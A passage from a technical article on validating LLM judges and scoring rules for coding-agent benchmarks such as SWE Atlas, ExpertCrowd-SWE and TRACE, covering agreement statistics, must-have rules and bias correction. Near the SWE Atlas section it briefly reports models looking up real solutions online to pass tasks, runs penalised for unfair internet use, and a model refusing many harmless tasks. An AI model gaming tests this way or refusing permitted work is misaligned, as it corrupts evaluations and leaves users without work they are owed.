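4. The team froze the reference scores, the list of qualities and their weights.
5. The judge scored the results with the human rubric. Where it disagreed with the reference, the team revised its instructions, and repeated this several times.

Freezing the human scores before step 5 prevents the team from improving agreement by shifting those scores towards the judge's. The revisions specified what evidence to look for, how serious a fault must be for the judge to deduct a point, and which quality each fault belongs under, so that the judge doesn't count the same fault twice.

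The judge scored each result three times, gathering fresh evidence each time, and the rounded average became its final score. Shi and colleagues compared the 616 final scores (56 results on 11 qualities) with the reference.

The main figure reported is agreement on whether a result is usable, meaning it scores above 0. The judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with it 92.9% of the time on average. On exact scores, the judge matched or beat the annotators on some qualities, including architecture and feature richness, but did worse on several others, particularly some that require running the program or looking at it.

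Kappa for the exact scores gives a much less favourable picture:

| Quality | Annotators with each other | Annotators with the reference | Judge with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 0.622 | 0.762 | 0.287 |
| Requirement implementation | 0.303 | 0.532 | 0.188 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.527 | 0.732 | 0.138 |
| Robustness | 0.074 | 0.452 | 0.000 |
| Architecture | 0.317 | 0.397 | 0.387 |
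| Feature richness | 0.289 | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| Weighted average of all 11 | 0.341 | 0.542 | 0.173 |

The usable-or-not figure is easy to achieve if few results deserve a 0. If 93% of the reference scores were above 0, a judge that gave everything a 1 would also agree 93% of the time. Something like this may have happened with robustness, where the judge's kappa was exactly 0 with both the reference and the annotators, yet its score was never more than one point from the reference. A judge that gave every result a 1 would produce this pattern.

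Low kappas can also come from lopsided scores, as in the earlier examples, and the reference is biased towards the annotators because the third person had read their reasons. Comparing the judge directly with the annotators avoids this bias, but their average kappa was still only 0.144, against 0.341 between the two annotators. Even 0.341 is rather low for a rubric that the team had revised to make people agree.

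The judge's agreement figures may also be too high. Shi and colleagues revised the instructions against the human scores and appear to have measured agreement on the same 56 results. They describe no held-out set, meaning results not used in the revision. If a team tries many versions of a prompt on 56 results and keeps the best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck.

A team can avoid this by setting aside about half of its labelled tasks before the first revision and testing the finished judge on them once. It should split by task, because patches for the same bug often share a fault. If those patches fell on both sides of the split, instructions that mention the fault would look more general than they are.

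### Does improvement after feedback support the rubric?

Shi and colleagues also turned the judge's criticisms into instructions and had each coding agent use them to revise its own work. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 points out of 100 across 19 combinations of a model and an agent program. The largest rise was from 76.85 to 96.13, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code. They take these gains as further evidence that the rubric captures meaningful aspects of quality.

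The same rubric produced the feedback and scored the revisions, so the gain in scores doesn't show that users would prefer the revised work. If a rubric rewarded long comments, for example, agents following its feedback would write longer comments and score higher, whether or not anyone wanted them. The gain does show that agents can act on the feedback.

As a control, every combination also revised the same first versions separately, using only the original request. Scores rose by about 4.3 points on average, less than half of the gain with feedback, so a second attempt alone can't account for the whole gain. But the same rubric scored the control revisions, so this comparison has the same weakness. In the 18 combinations with a task-by-task breakdown, about a fifth of the tasks scored lower after the revision with feedback.

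The individual cases are more convincing where a program's behaviour confirms the improvement. One task was to add a login service that other programs could call. The first version didn't compile. After feedback, the service compiled and answered login requests correctly, which anyone could verify without the rubric.

The same case also shows the problem. According to Shi and colleagues, the task was to add the service to an existing application, but the revised version also included a web page with a login form. The score rose 51.5 points, about 24 of them from the three user-experience qualities: interface, presentation and extra features. A maintainer might well have asked the agent to remove the page.

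A fairer test would ask people who hadn't seen the rubric whether they would rather use the guided or the unguided revision, without telling them which was which. If they usually chose the guided one, that would be much stronger evidence for the rubric than a higher score from the rubric itself.

### When a judge can replace a person

Other coding benchmarks, including *SWE Atlas*, also check their judges. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, and assessed the code with both scripts and an LLM judge. The scripts check exact rules, such as whether the code uses a forbidden library. The judge assesses questions such as whether a program keeps data in memory when it should store it on disk. This division is sensible because a script applies an exact rule the same way every time.

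Several people reviewed the same submissions as the judge, and their majority verdict served as the reference. On yes/no rules, the judge's accuracy was 0.852 and its kappa 0.710. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.49, so the accuracy doesn't come from one answer being far more common than the other. Lu and colleagues also report that the judge's readability scores correlated strongly with people's, though a correlation can't show whether the judge is too generous.

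Whether 0.852 is good enough depends on how well another person would have done. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this. It needs at least three annotators and, in their estimate, 50 to 100 labelled examples:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each example, compare how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with the person left out.
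3. Calculate the share of examples on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

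Suppose three engineers label 100 patches on one criterion, and the team compares the judge with the first engineer by how well each agrees with the other two. The judge agrees better on eight patches, the engineer agrees better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.88 and the engineer's is 0.92. With ε = 0.2, the judge's share has to exceed 0.92 − 0.2 = 0.72, and it does by a clearly significant margin. With ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.82, and the judge's share is no longer significantly above it.

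Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to replace. The judge therefore gets the most leeway when it is compared with the most skilled annotators. In the example, it passes even though the engineer did slightly better. A benchmark team should choose ε before seeing the results, and could reasonably set it lower for must-have criteria.

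Calderon and colleagues compare judges by averaging each judge's share over all the annotators. The average estimates how often the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen person.

It would be hard for most coding benchmarks to have the same three engineers label every example. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of examples with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. For example, if human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. The judge passes if the resampling shows with 95% confidence that alpha falls by less than the allowed amount.

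The test often needed only about 100 examples. In simulations with that many, it accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues also ran the test on 20 real datasets with 18 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6. The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. None of the datasets involved judging code, so these figures don't show how often a judge would pass the test when judging patches. They do suggest that even fairly new models need checking for each task.

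Both tests compare the judge with what people agree on, so they can't reveal mistakes that people share. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is little common judgment for a model to reproduce. In the study by Messer and colleagues, alpha was below that level for code elegance, readability and documentation, so passing the test on those criteria would have meant little.

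A team should run the test separately for each kind of criterion. Calderon and colleagues found that models could judge the colours in photographs of skin lesions as well as people but struggled with the shapes. For code, a judge might pass the test when assessing whether errors reach the caller but fail it when assessing whether a patch follows the project's conventions. The team could then let the judge handle the first kind of criterion and have engineers assess the second.

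## Turning verdicts into a benchmark score

A benchmark needs a rule for turning a judge's verdicts on every patch into a score. The rule determines things the criteria leave open, such as whether tidy code can make up for a hidden error. Two reasonable rules can rank the same patches in opposite orders, and a judge's mistakes distort the score far more under some rules than others.

### The main scoring rules

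The simplest rule is a weighted average:

score = Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i

Here v_i is 1 if the patch meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the criterion's weight. With equal weights, the score is the share of criteria met. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights for faults. A fault lowers the numerator, the denominator includes only the positive weights, and any score below 0 is set to 0.

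The rule also has to cover criteria that the judge marks "cannot assess". Suppose a patch meets six of ten equally weighted criteria and fails two, and the judge can't assess the other two. Skipping those two gives a score of 6/8, or 0.75, while counting them as unmet gives 0.6.

Under a must-have rule, a patch passes only if v_i is 1 for every must-have criterion. The benchmark score is the share of patches that pass. The remaining criteria only help diagnose weaknesses.

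A weighted tree, the structure that *SLR-Eval* uses, averages the criteria within each topic and then averages the topics:

topic score = Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i, over the criteria in the topic

total score = Σ u_k t_k / Σ u_k

Here t_k is the score for topic *k* and u_k is its weight. Suppose the online shop's rubric has three criteria on behaviour, which has weight 3, and two on conventions, which has weight 1. Each behaviour criterion counts for a quarter of the score and each convention criterion for an eighth. The patch that catches every error fails one criterion in each topic, so it scores 0.625.

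Tests can enter the score in two ways. *SWE Atlas* requires a patch to pass the tests and also meet every must-have criterion, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, instead turn most of the tests into weighted criteria. Their benchmark has 100 tasks by practising engineers, and its rule has three parts:

- If the patch breaks a basic condition, such as leaving the repository's own tests untouched, it scores 0.
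- If it fails a must-have criterion, it gets its weighted average or a fixed cap (for example 0.60), whichever is lower.
- Otherwise it gets its weighted average.

*FrontierCode* is stricter. A patch that fails any must-have criterion scores 0, and any other patch gets its weighted average. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the benchmark averages five runs and gives 0 to runs that used the internet unfairly.

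### When the rule reverses the ranking

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, four of them must-haves. Patch A meets every criterion except one must-have. Patch B meets all four must-haves but only two of the other six criteria.

| Scoring rule | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average in which each must-have counts three times | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Tree with the must-haves as one topic (weight 3) and the rest as another (weight 1) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
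| Average, capped at 0.60 if a must-have fails | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average, or 0 if a must-have fails | 0 | 0.60 |
| All must-haves | Fail | Pass |

A large weight is a poor substitute for a must-have rule. If each must-have counts *w* times as much as the other criteria, A scores 3w + 6 points and B scores 4w + 2, so B wins only when *w* is above 4. Many rubrics use weights from 1 to 3, where A always scores higher.

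If the benchmark is meant to measure how often a maintainer could merge the result, B should score higher, because A is unacceptable as it stands. Partial credit is more useful for comparing models that rarely finish a task. Results from *ExpertCrowd-SWE* show both effects. The last column adds back the points that each model lost to failed must-haves and basic conditions.

| Model | Runs with full credit | Score | Score without the must-have rules |
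|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 46.5 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2 | 35.1 |

Counting only full credit would put the bottom four models within about three points of each other. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. Vrdoljak and colleagues write that the ranking would be the same without the must-have rules, but by their figures Grok 4.6 would move from last place to fifth. The order of the top four would stay the same, and the bottom three are statistically indistinguishable, so the change means little.

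The rules matter more on individual tasks. On a task about cancelling work in a job queue, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a basic condition and scored 0 in all five runs, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

A benchmark that runs each task several times also needs a rule for combining the results. In five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9. A developer who can check several attempts might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to work might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

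### How judge errors add up

Requiring a patch to meet every criterion magnifies the judge's mistakes, as the example with duplicate criteria showed, and the effect is much larger in a long rubric. If a patch meets all 17 must-have criteria, and the judge independently marks each one as met with probability 0.95, the patch passes with probability 0.95^17, or about 42%. Under a weighted average, its expected score would be 0.95.

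Using several judges can help or hurt, depending on how the benchmark combines their votes:

| How the benchmark decides each criterion | One met criterion recognised | Good patch passes all 17 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, right 95% of the time | 95% | 42% |
| One judge, right 99% of the time | 99% | 84% |
| Majority of three judges, each right 95% of the time | 99.3% | 88% |
| "Met" only if all three judges say so | 85.7% | 7% |

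The opposite error, passing a bad patch, is much less likely. A patch that fails one of the 17 criteria passes only if the judge misses that fault and gets the other 16 right, which has about a 2% chance at 95% accuracy. The rule therefore makes scores too low and narrows the gap between models. If two models produce acceptable patches 60% and 40% of the time, and each bad patch fails one criterion, their benchmark scores would be about 26% and 18%.

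These figures assume independent errors, but real errors tend to cluster. If the judge misreads an entire patch 5% of the time and is otherwise perfect, it still judges 95% of met criteria correctly, but a good patch passes 95% of the time instead of 42%. Clustering can also lower the pass rate. If the judge always rejects one criterion and gets the other 16 right, its accuracy on good patches is 94%, yet no patch passes. Accuracy on single verdicts is therefore a poor guide to the final score, and a team should also measure how often the judge and the human labels agree on whether the whole patch passes.

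### Hidden weights

Overlapping criteria give some faults more weight than intended. The duplicates in the shop's rubric did this, and a fixed formula can do it too. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), which scores AI reviewers' comments on pull requests, combines eight quantities, including precision (weight 0.25), the share of comments that the benchmark confirms (weight 0.05) and the share that the reviewer invented (a penalty of 0.25).

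Suppose a review has nine confirmed comments and one invented one. The penalty for the invented comment lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. The comment also reduces the confirmed share, which takes off another 0.005, and if it counts as wrong when precision is calculated, that takes off 0.025 more. The total loss is then 0.055, more than twice the penalty alone. That may be a reasonable deduction for an invented comment, but its size isn't obvious from the formula.

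A criterion's influence also depends on how much patches differ on it. A criterion with weight 3 that 99% of patches meet affects the ranking less than one with weight 1 that half of them meet.

### SWE Atlas

*SWE Atlas*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, combines tests with must-have criteria. Professional engineers wrote its 284 tasks, which come from 18 open-source repositories, along with the rubrics and reference solutions. Three experts then checked every task independently, and Raghavendra and colleagues dropped any criterion that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

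| Kind of task | Tasks | Criteria per task | What a submission has to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | 124 | 10.5 | Every criterion |
| Writing tests | 90 | 17.1 | A check of the agent's list of its tests, a mutation check and all must-haves |
| Refactoring | 70 | 17.4 | The project's tests and all must-haves |

The mutation check runs the agent's tests twice, once on the working code and once after replacing the code under test with an empty stub. The tests should pass the first time and fail the second. On one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that checked that a function returned 0, and the stub also returned 0. The test passed both times, so it didn't detect that the function's code had been removed.

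For test writing, the must-haves cover only whether the tests include all the required cases. Criteria about where the tests belong and whether they reuse the project's helpers don't affect the score. For refactoring, the must-haves cover the restructuring itself, the removal of leftover code and the absence of certain faults. Criteria about documentation don't affect the score.

One refactoring task asks the agent to move the code that deletes a customer's domain into a separate function. The must-haves require the old code to call the new function and the agent to remove four unused imports. Another must-have requires a function with a particular name in a particular file, although the published request doesn't specify the name or the file. This might be fair if the agent also receives a description of the new interface, as it does in 64% of the refactoring tasks. Otherwise, if a solution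 must meet every must-have to pass, a good one could fail the whole task because of one name.

On refactoring, Raghavendra and colleagues report that models pass the tests on 65% to 75% of tasks, but weaker models meet all the rubric's must-have criteria on fewer than 35% and stronger ones on up to 55%. Models often copy code elsewhere without removing the original, or update only some of the places that use it. For test writing, the gap between the mutation check and the rubric is smaller, about 10 to 15 points. The paper attributes the difference to preserved behaviour being a weaker signal than a test's ability to detect missing code.

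Judge errors could account for part of both gaps. As a check, people and three LLM judges each gave 200 verdicts on answers from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Agreement with people (kappa) was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which became the judge. In a separate test of consistency, not accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 30 answers about codebases five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the 510 criteria.

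A kappa of 0.88 corresponds to about 94% agreement if met and unmet criteria are equally common. If the judge recognised each met criterion independently with that probability, even a perfect agent would pass only 0.94^10.5, or 52%, of the codebase questions. The leading agent now passes 63%, so errors evidently compound less than this calculation predicts. Either the judge is more than 94% accurate on met criteria, its errors cluster, or some of the disagreements were human mistakes. Nobody has measured how often the judge gets the overall result right.

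The models in the paper are now old. Raghavendra and colleagues keep a leaderboard for each kind of task, with these more recent results:

| Kind of task | Best in the paper | More recent results |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | GPT-5.4, 40.8% | Claude Opus 5, 63.2%; Claude Fable 5.1, 60.0%; GPT-6 Astra, 59.1% |
| Writing tests | GPT-5.4, 44.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67.0%; Claude Opus 5, 62.2%; GPT-6 Astra, 50.7% |
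| Refactoring | Claude Opus 4.7, 48.6% | Claude Fable 5, 54.8% (June 2026) |

The margins of error are about five to seven points, so the three leaders on codebase questions are too close to rank. None of the lists includes Claude Opus 5.5. The judge is still Claude Opus 4.5, and it was compared with people only on answers from models of its own generation.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark handles copied solutions and failed runs. Raghavendra and colleagues changed the test-writing tasks in July because newer models had started looking up the real solutions online or in installed packages. They also count a refusal as a failure, and Claude Fable 5 refused unusually many harmless tasks because they triggered its security filters. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* excludes and repeats runs that hit a limit on steps or output length, which happened 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 times with Claude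 Opus 5.5. A team that wants to know what users would experience should probably count such runs as failures.

### Who sets the weights, and how much they matter

In *FrontierCode*, the maintainer who writes a task decides which criteria are required and how much each one counts. Lu and colleagues then have the maintainer write four solutions of deliberately different quality, meant to cover the range from 0 to 100%, to check that the scores separate them. Task writers also set the weights in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, while in *Trace2Eval* experts set the weights for the three groups of qualities.

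Models can propose weights too. For *SLR-Eval*, three LLM judges compare related criteria, give each a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and explain why. A majority vote sets each weight, and researchers inspect them all and settle ties.

A team can also estimate each criterion's weight from overall grades. Rao and Callison-Burch had chemistry exams with a total mark for each answer and verdicts on each criterion, but not the points each criterion was worth. They used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the totals. For three of the four questions, the weights were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks, presumably because the graders had added up points. Maintainers' overall ratings of patches would be much noisier, but a regression could still show, for example, that maintainers give hidden errors far more weight than the rubric does.

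Testing sensitivity to the weights costs almost nothing, because the verdicts stay the same and only the arithmetic changes. A team can recalculate the ranking in several ways:

- with equal weights;
- with a few hundred random sets of weights that the maintainers would all consider defensible;
- with each must-have in turn made optional;
- without any penalties.

A benchmark should then report how often each pair of models changes places under different scoring rules. In *SLR-Eval*, equal weights hardly changed the order of the agents, but the penalty for contradicting the experts changed some conclusions. It lowered the score of Grok 4.6 at high effort from 0.304 to 0.223. It also made the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash fall slightly at higher effort settings, where they had otherwise stayed flat.

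Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the weights. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three AI research assistants with the same rubrics and two different judges. OpenAI's assistant scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges ranked Google's assistant first, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing a second judge costs more than testing new weights because it requires new verdicts, but a team could do it on a sample of tasks.

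The choice of tasks adds uncertainty even when the rule and judge are fixed. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, margins of error are 0.4 to 1.9 points for repeated runs on the same tasks, and 3.3 to 5.5 points when allowing for a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. Comparing two models task by task is more precise than comparing their separate margins, but Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra still has an interval from −1.4 to +9.7, so it could be due to the choice of tasks.

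### Correcting a score with human labels

If a judge is too lenient, running it on more patches gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Prediction-powered inference corrects this by having people label a small random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula, which in words is:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate − judge's average error in the labelled sample

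The error on a patch is +1 if the judge passes it and people don't, −1 if people pass it and the judge doesn't, and 0 if they agree.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of 2,000 patches from one model. Engineers label another 200 patches from the same model, chosen at random, and the judge assesses those too:

| | Engineers pass the patch | Engineers fail the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the patch | 92 | 24 |
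| Judge fails the patch | 8 | 76 |

The average error is (24 − 8) / 200 = 0.08, so the corrected pass rate is 60% − 8%, or 52%. Its variance is:

p(1 − p) / n + (d − b²) / m

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the n patches without human labels, d is the share of the m labelled patches on which judge and engineers disagree, and b is the average error. In this case, 0.24/2,000 + (0.16 − 0.0064)/200 = 0.00089. Its square root, 0.030, gives a 95% margin of 5.8 points.

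| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±2.1 points |
| Engineers alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Judge corrected with the engineers' labels | 52% | ±5.8 points |

The judge's own margin is the narrowest, but it is the most misleading because it omits the judge's bias. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 280 human labels, so the 2,000 automatic results have saved the engineers some 80 labels. If the judge disagreed with the engineers on only 6% of patches and had an average error of 2 points, the margin would be 4.0 points, as precise as an estimate from nearly 600 human labels. But if it disagreed on 30% of patches and its average error was still 8 points, the margin would grow to 7.8 points, and the team would do better to use the human labels alone.

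A tuned version of the method avoids that problem:

corrected pass rate = engineers' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other patches − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

The estimate uses only the engineers' labels when λ = 0 and equals the earlier 50% + (60% − 58%) = 52% when λ = 1. The best λ depends on how well the judge tracks the engineers. In this example it is about 0.6, which narrows the margin to about 5.3 points.

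An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen method, instead estimates how often the judge correctly identifies good and bad patches, then uses those rates to correct the judge's pass rate. Here the corrected rate is 53%. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is less precise in large samples than even the untuned version of prediction-powered inference.

Very small samples of human labels remain a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correction sometimes did worse than using those few labels alone, and its software requires at least 15 labelled items. In its simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores found differences that didn't exist, while the corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate.

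For a coding benchmark, the engineers should label whether the whole patch passes, because that is the result the benchmark reports. The sample should include patches from every model, and the team should correct each model's score separately, because a judge may be more lenient towards one model's style than another's. The team should leave out patches that it used to revise the judge's instructions, and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole tasks. The correction removes the judge's bias only relative to the engineers' labels, so if the engineers use the benchmark's rubric and it lacks an important criterion, the corrected score will still be too high.

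## Testing whether the rubric measures what developers value

A rubric can have clear criteria, consistent raters and an accurate judge and still measure something developers don't care about. Suppose the online shop's rubric required a comment above every line of code. Two engineers would agree almost perfectly on which patches meet that criterion, and an LLM judge would agree with both, but those patches would be no better than the rest. High agreement shows only that people and judges apply a criterion the same way. Validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure, needs evidence from outside the rubric.

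A judge can also match people's overall preferences for poor reasons. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) studied language models as reviewers of refactorings. The models could often reproduce the preferences of people who had little context, but they disagreed with people partly because they lacked context and relied on superficial style. A judge that relies on style does well as long as the tidier version is also the better one. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues) found that changing only superficial features of code, such as variable names, comments or formatting, can raise or lower judges' scores.

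### Four tests of validity

| Test | What the team does | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' choices | Checks whether scores predict which of two answers developers picked | Developers who choose quickly may miss faults |
| Reasons | Collects new reasons for accepting or rejecting code and counts how many match a criterion | A rubric can mention every reason and still weight them badly |
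| Merge decisions | Checks whether patches that maintainers would merge score higher than those they would reject | Maintainers sometimes reject good patches |
| Optimisation | Improves patches until their scores rise, then asks people who haven't seen the rubric to compare the old and new versions | Mild optimisation may not expose a weakness that stronger optimisation would |

Testing whether a rubric covers developers' reasons requires reasons that nobody used to write it, otherwise coverage is high by construction. Even then, covering more reasons doesn't guarantee better scores. *From Metrics to Models* (2026) collected 1.4 million readability evaluations from ten models, covering 656 pieces of code. Prompts based on developers' criteria raised one measure of coverage for Java from 15% to 94%, but the scores became more variable. The correlation with human ratings was weak for Java (0.25)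 and practically zero for Python (0.02) and CUDA, a language for graphics processors (0.00).

The best way to test a rubric against merge decisions is to compare patches for the same bug. Across different bugs, a rubric can look valid merely because easy bugs get both higher scores and more approvals. METR found that maintainers' own verdicts are inconsistent, so no rubric can match every decision.

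### How TRACE compares judges with developers

The most detailed test against developers' choices is the preference analysis in TRACE, for which Mittal and colleagues built the three shared rubrics described earlier. They used about 500 choices in each of three settings:

- **Completion.** Developers accepted one of two suggestions in *Copilot Arena*.
- **Edits.** As LMArena's *Code Editing in Copilot Arena* describes, the editor shows both suggestions as marked changes to the file, and the developer votes for one.
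- **Chat.** Users of a public website compare answers from two models. Mittal and colleagues kept only coding requests in which both answers contained code in the same programming language.

They tested 13 judges. Seven are general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and four are models trained specifically for judging. The other two are reward models, which give each answer a numerical score by itself. The analysis has four steps:

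1. Each judge picks the better answer in every pair, and does so again with the answers swapped.
2. GPT-5.1 compares the two answers on each of the ten criteria for that setting. The score is −1 if the first answer is better on the criterion, 1 if the second is, and 0 if they are equal. GPT-5.1 also sees both orders, and a contradictory result becomes 0.
3. A logistic regression finds the weights with which these scores best predict the developers' choices. A separate regression does the same for each judge's choices.
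4. The researchers compare each judge's weights with the developers' weights.

A logistic regression usually has this form:

log(odds of choosing the second answer) = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten criteria, b₁ to b₁₀ are their weights, and b₀ measures any general tendency to choose the second answer. If the weight for clarity is 0.5, being clearer multiplies the second answer's odds of being chosen by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the two answers were otherwise equal, this would raise its chance from 50% to 62%.

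Mittal and colleagues measured uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the regression on many random resamples of the data. They counted a gap as significant if the 95% interval for the judge's weight excluded the developers' weight.

### Where judges and developers differ

This test found 35 gaps between a judge and the developers: 16 in completion, 6 in edits and 13 in chat. The gaps involve 17 of the 30 criteria. Nine of those criteria show a gap for only one judge, and the table lists the other eight.

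| Setting | Criterion | Judges that give it more weight than developers do | Judges that give it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicitness and Clarity | 0 | 5 |
| Completion | Functional and Logical Alignment | 4 | 0 |
| Completion | Flexibility and Generality | 2 | 0 |
| Completion | Engagement and User Interaction | 2 | 0 |
| Edits | Explicitness and Clarity | 1 | 2 |
| Chat | Code Explanation and Clarity | 4 | 0 |
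| Chat | Domain-Specific Detail and Technical Creativity | 0 | 3 |
| Chat | Completeness and Precision | 1 | 2 |

For completions, judges give less weight than developers to clarity and more to whether the code matches the expected behaviour. Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges concentrate on what can be checked in the code itself, while clarity depends partly on team conventions that judges don't have access to. In chat, judges favour answers with more explanation, which developers tend to mark down. They also undervalue answers adapted to the user's problem. The results for edits are less consistent. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B give clarity too little weight, while Skywork Critic, one of the models trained for judging, gives it too much.

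The finding about explanations applies to a selected group of requests, because Mittal and colleagues removed chats in which the user mainly wanted something explained. The remaining users were mostly asking for code and would have less patience for a long explanation than a student who had asked how a program works.

The names of the criteria can also mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants a function that counts, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a share price no higher than that day's. One completion handles the first day in a separate line, and the other covers every day in a single loop. GPT-5.1 rated the separate line as clearer but the single loop as better on "Functional and Logical Alignment", because the loop strayed less from a minimal pattern. The developer chose the version with the separate line, while five of the eight judges with a consistent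 preference chose the loop. Here the "functional" criterion seems to reward compact style rather than working code. Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges overvalue functional code, but that holds only if GPT-5.1 usually applied the criterion as its name suggests.

GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.905 between runs, so they are consistent, but they may still be wrong. Engineers could score 50 pairs on the same criteria to check them. It would also help to check whether GPT-5.1 rates clarity more like GPT-5, one of the judges, than like the developers.

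### How firm are the gaps?

Comparing 13 judges with the developers on 30 criteria takes 390 tests. Even if no judge differed from the developers, tests with a 5% error rate would flag about 20 gaps by chance. The tests also treat the developers' weights as exact, although those weights are estimated from the same limited data and have margins of error. Some of the 35 gaps are therefore probably not real.

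The abstract of the study's full paper reports 35 sources of misalignment, while Mittal and colleagues report 8 misaligned criteria in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The ICML abstract doesn't list the eight, so they may not be the same as those in the table. A count of criteria is more useful than a count of gaps, because a benchmark team wants to know which qualities judges in general misjudge. The best way to find out is to pool the differences across judges, as a meta-analysis does, so that one judge's chance deviation averages out and opposite gaps, like those for clarity in edits, partly cancel.

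A judge can have larger weights than developers and still share their priorities. The judge is a single model, while the developers are many people with different tastes, some of whom chose carelessly. Random choices push all the developers' weights towards zero, so a judge with the same priorities but more consistent choices would appear to overweight everything developers value. A fairer comparison would use relative weights, such as how much clarity counts compared with conciseness.

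Developers often accept the first suggestion without looking at the second, so Mittal and colleagues kept only the completion data in which the developer accepted the second. This is a sensible way to find deliberate choices, but it means the second suggestion is always the preferred one. An ordinary logistic regression could then predict every human choice from the constant b₀ alone and would give no information about which criteria developers value.

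The researchers could easily have fixed this by leaving out the constant or by randomly swapping the order of the answers before fitting the regression. The paper doesn't say whether they did either. They probably did something similar, because otherwise the developers' weights would be near zero and the reported gaps would mean that five judges penalize clear code. The selection may still affect the results. A developer who rejects the first suggestion has often seen a fault in it, so visible faults may count for more in these data than in everyday use.

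### Position bias and the accuracy figures

According to the ICML abstract, even the best judges agree with developers only 6–18 percentage points above chance. These figures come from cases in which the judge kept its choice after the order of the answers was swapped. The best scores on those cases were 68.1% for completion, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat, compared with 50% for guessing.

Leaving out inconsistent choices hides position bias, which was severe. Atla Selene 1, a model trained for judging, has the best chat score, but that score covers only 36% of the pairs. On the other 64%, the model either changed its choice or gave no usable answer. A judge guessing at random would change its choice only half the time. Some chats were also too long for the model to read in full, which probably contributed to the problem. All the judges' prompts told them to avoid position bias, so the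 instruction alone wasn't enough to prevent it.

The paper also reports plain accuracy, which counts a changed choice as wrong. Random guessing then scores about 25%, because a guesser picks the same answer twice half the time and is right in half of those cases. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0. Reward models score each answer separately, so their choice can't change and guessing still scores 50%. GPT-5 mini's 41.6% on edits is therefore well above guessing, while PairRM, a small reward model, scores 47.0%, slightly below guessing.

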